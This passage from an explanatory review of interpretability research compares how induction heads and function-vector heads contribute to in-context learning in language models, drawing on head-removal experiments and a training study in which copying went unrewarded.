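They invented tasks that the models couldn't have learned in training. In one, the label is "Foo" if four letters alternate, as in *X H X H*, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, the label depends on whether five letters are symmetrical around the middle one. In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might get one label and a piece of furniture followed by a profession another. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt for two labels and 20 for four.

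| Model and task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, symmetrical letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
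| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten high-scoring heads from Llama-3-8B's 1,024 lowered its performance on alternating letters by 31.6 percentage points, while removing random heads lowered it by 5.4. The effect is large and the control is good, so heads with high prefix-matching scores clearly matter for these tasks.

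Crosbie and Shutova also tested standard classification tasks. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the top heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On a hate-speech dataset, removing the top heads was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

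These percentages can make small effects look large. If examples raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, a two-point drop counts as losing 100% of the benefit.

Their last experiment kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In the letter tasks, that meant blocking attention to labels, colons and line breaks. If a head is useful only for induction, this should reduce accuracy about as much as removing the head. With 3% of heads blocked, accuracy on alternating letters fell to 58.7% in Llama-3-8B, close to the result of full removal. In InternLM2-20B it fell to 61.2%, well below the 72.5% for removal. One possible reason is that a blocked head must attend to other tokens and may produce misleading output, whereas the average output used for removal is neutral.

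Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their induction pattern. The experiment shows that attention to the labels matters, but heads other than induction heads also attend to labels.

### Function-vector heads

In a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right answer is *Cairo*, which an induction head can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified function-vector heads, which help with tasks like this. Adding these heads' representation of the task to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task.

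To score a head, a researcher first averages its output over many prompts for one task. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average output. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$FV(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h \text{ set to its task average}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

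In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the strongest of these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. Some of them also have high prefix-matching scores. Others have the same attention pattern on few-shot prompts but don't produce the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so a survey that uses only random tokens would miss them.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* scored every head on both measures in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. The function-vector heads are in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

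When the study removed heads purely by score, removing either kind did more damage than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most. The two scores are correlated, so some heads might do both jobs. To account for this, the study then removed induction heads in order of score but skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and did the reverse for function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way did about as little damage as removing random ones, but removing function-vector heads still did a lot. The gap widened with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head were about equally important.

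The study suggests two explanations for why many function-vector heads begin training as strong induction heads and later score lower on induction. Induction might be an early stage that training replaces with something more useful. Or these heads might perform induction alongside another function, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

The study leans towards the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm, which suggests that induction isn't part of how they work. But that explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never have high induction scores during training.

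The function-vector label also covers heads with opposite effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tested three Pythia models on two families of tasks and found that zeroing one group of these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task family. Removing function-vector heads as one group therefore probably understates how much the helpful ones contribute.

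### Why the results disagree

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* attributes most of its disagreement with earlier work to the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. On this measure, the newer study's results match theirs in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap in damage shrank as models grew.

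Kapl and colleagues repeated the protocol on their three 3-billion-parameter models and found the same split. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss. They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads appeared early in the text and then stayed roughly constant, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

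This pattern explains much of the split, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels any damage that is the same at both positions. Some invented numbers make this easier to see:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

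Removing the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions here, yet the difference in loss doesn't change. In the ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues trained, function-vector heads remained the more important kind throughout the 4,096-token context. Induction heads overtook them later in the text only in the two models that reuse layers.

The metric can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, though, because they measured few-shot accuracy too.

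**Overlap with function-vector heads.** Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function-vector heads, so they may have removed some by accident. This probably explains only a small part of their result. In most of the other study's models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score don't overlap, so protecting the top function-vector heads makes no difference until more than 2% of heads are removed. Removing heads in order of induction score would reach most function-vector heads only at around 5% to 10%.

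Crosbie and Shutova got large effects from removing 1% of heads, which is ten heads in Llama-3-8B. Even at the other study's highest overlap, 15%, only one or two of those ten would be strong function-vector heads. One or two heads can matter a good deal, so the overlap could still explain the effects. Repeating the experiment without removing function-vector heads would settle the question, but apparently nobody has published that test.

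The kind of task is a better explanation. In every task Crosbie and Shutova used, the answer is one of a few labels that appear in the examples. A head that finds the most similar example and copies its label will do well. The other study drew most of its tasks from a collection that includes antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, where the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. The contrast isn't complete, because the other study also used four tasks about keeping track of which items in a prompt belong together.

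Label copying can account for much of a model's accuracy, as results from Şahin and colleagues show. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model got 64.6% right on sentiment when given five examples. When they left out every example whose label matched the correct answer, accuracy fell to 2.7%. The same change made almost no difference on capital cities (29.6% and 30.7%). This small model was apparently repeating labels more than judging sentiment. Llama-3-8B is far more capable and may rely less on repetition, but label copying could also explain why removing 1% of its heads eliminated the benefit of examples on sentiment.

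The removal experiments of Feucht and colleagues on Llama-2-7b, where losing token-copying heads damaged copying but not translation, also support this explanation.

Bajaj and colleagues tested copying in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They listed 500 common words in random order, repeated one of them, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability fell from about 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some of those heads normally counteract induction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed almost no change, but it hardly favoured the right word even before any heads were removed.

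In a few-shot version of the experiment, the model sees lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and has to copy a new list. In the Llama and Qwen models, which could learn this task, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. So induction heads can be important for few-shot learning in fairly large models when the task is copying.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* is harder to fit with the other results. It tested its own models on 19 short tasks. Some involve picking an item from a list, and others involve changing an item's form, for instance by capitalising it. The table gives the change in average score relative to the intact model.

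| Model | Training text | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | natural | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | natural plus repeated snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | natural | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | natural plus repeated snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | natural | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | natural plus repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The study removed the top-scoring head in every layer, whether or not that head was good at induction, so some of the damage could come from heads that aren't induction heads. The study also didn't control for function vectors.

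Adding repeated snippets to the training data made the two smaller models develop induction heads in earlier layers, but these models depended less on their top heads than models trained on natural text did. The study suggests that the snippets produced extra induction heads that can act as backups. If so, a model with more high-scoring heads may be less affected by losing them.

### Training a model to copy less

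All of these experiments remove heads from a trained model, so they can't show whether the model needed induction heads to learn. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models with the Pythia architecture on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted from the loss.

In *moss tin oar elk tin oar*, for example, the final *oar* doesn't count because *tin oar* has already occurred. The second *tin* still counts because *elk* hasn't appeared before, so an induction head couldn't have predicted what follows it. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model still read them as context, but it got no reward for predicting them.

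| | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with prefix matching above 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Picking the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Judging sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Capital cities | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Average of 34 tasks that don't require copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34 tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

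The model trained with copying unrewarded was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. It was about as good at the other tasks, and better at them when copying from the examples could only mislead. Losing a third of the training signal doesn't explain the difference in copying. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, the model repeated random sequences about as well as the ordinary one after 5,000 steps (93.5% against 93.7%), while the model with copying unrewarded scored 13.3%.

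Function-vector heads still formed in this model, and removing them still did more damage than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores. This is evidence against a strong version of the idea that function-vector heads must start out as induction heads. In tests with the right answer kept out of the examples, the two models also began to improve at similar points in training, even though only one of them had a sudden rise in induction scores. In ordinary Pythia models, few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the same time as induction heads appear, but this result makes that timing weaker evidence that one causes the other.

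This experiment's evidence is limited because both models are weak, with average accuracies of only 4% to 6% on translation. The main comparison also uses only one training run for each condition, although two additional runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The second model kept some ability to copy, with accuracy on repeated random tokens 66% lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training. So this kind of few-shot learning needs much less induction than ordinary training produces, but it may still need some.

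The experiment also shows that prefix-matching scores can be misleading when training changes. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. Two of the ten made the correct token less likely in the ordinary model, compared with six in the model whose training did not reward copying.

### Important heads that the score misses

Induction heads depend on other heads that induction scores don't identify. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, removing only the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence when the next token in a sequence depends on a hidden context. It zeroed a group of heads whose output reveals which context applies. This made the models' predictions much worse and the induction heads'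 attention less accurate. Removing the same number of random heads affected the predictions much less.

Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model, they reset its weights to random values and continued training. The model ended up with three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as it would normally have had. They also tried adding a penalty for prefix matching to the loss. This lowered the scores, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences because its heads read the information from a neighbouring position instead.
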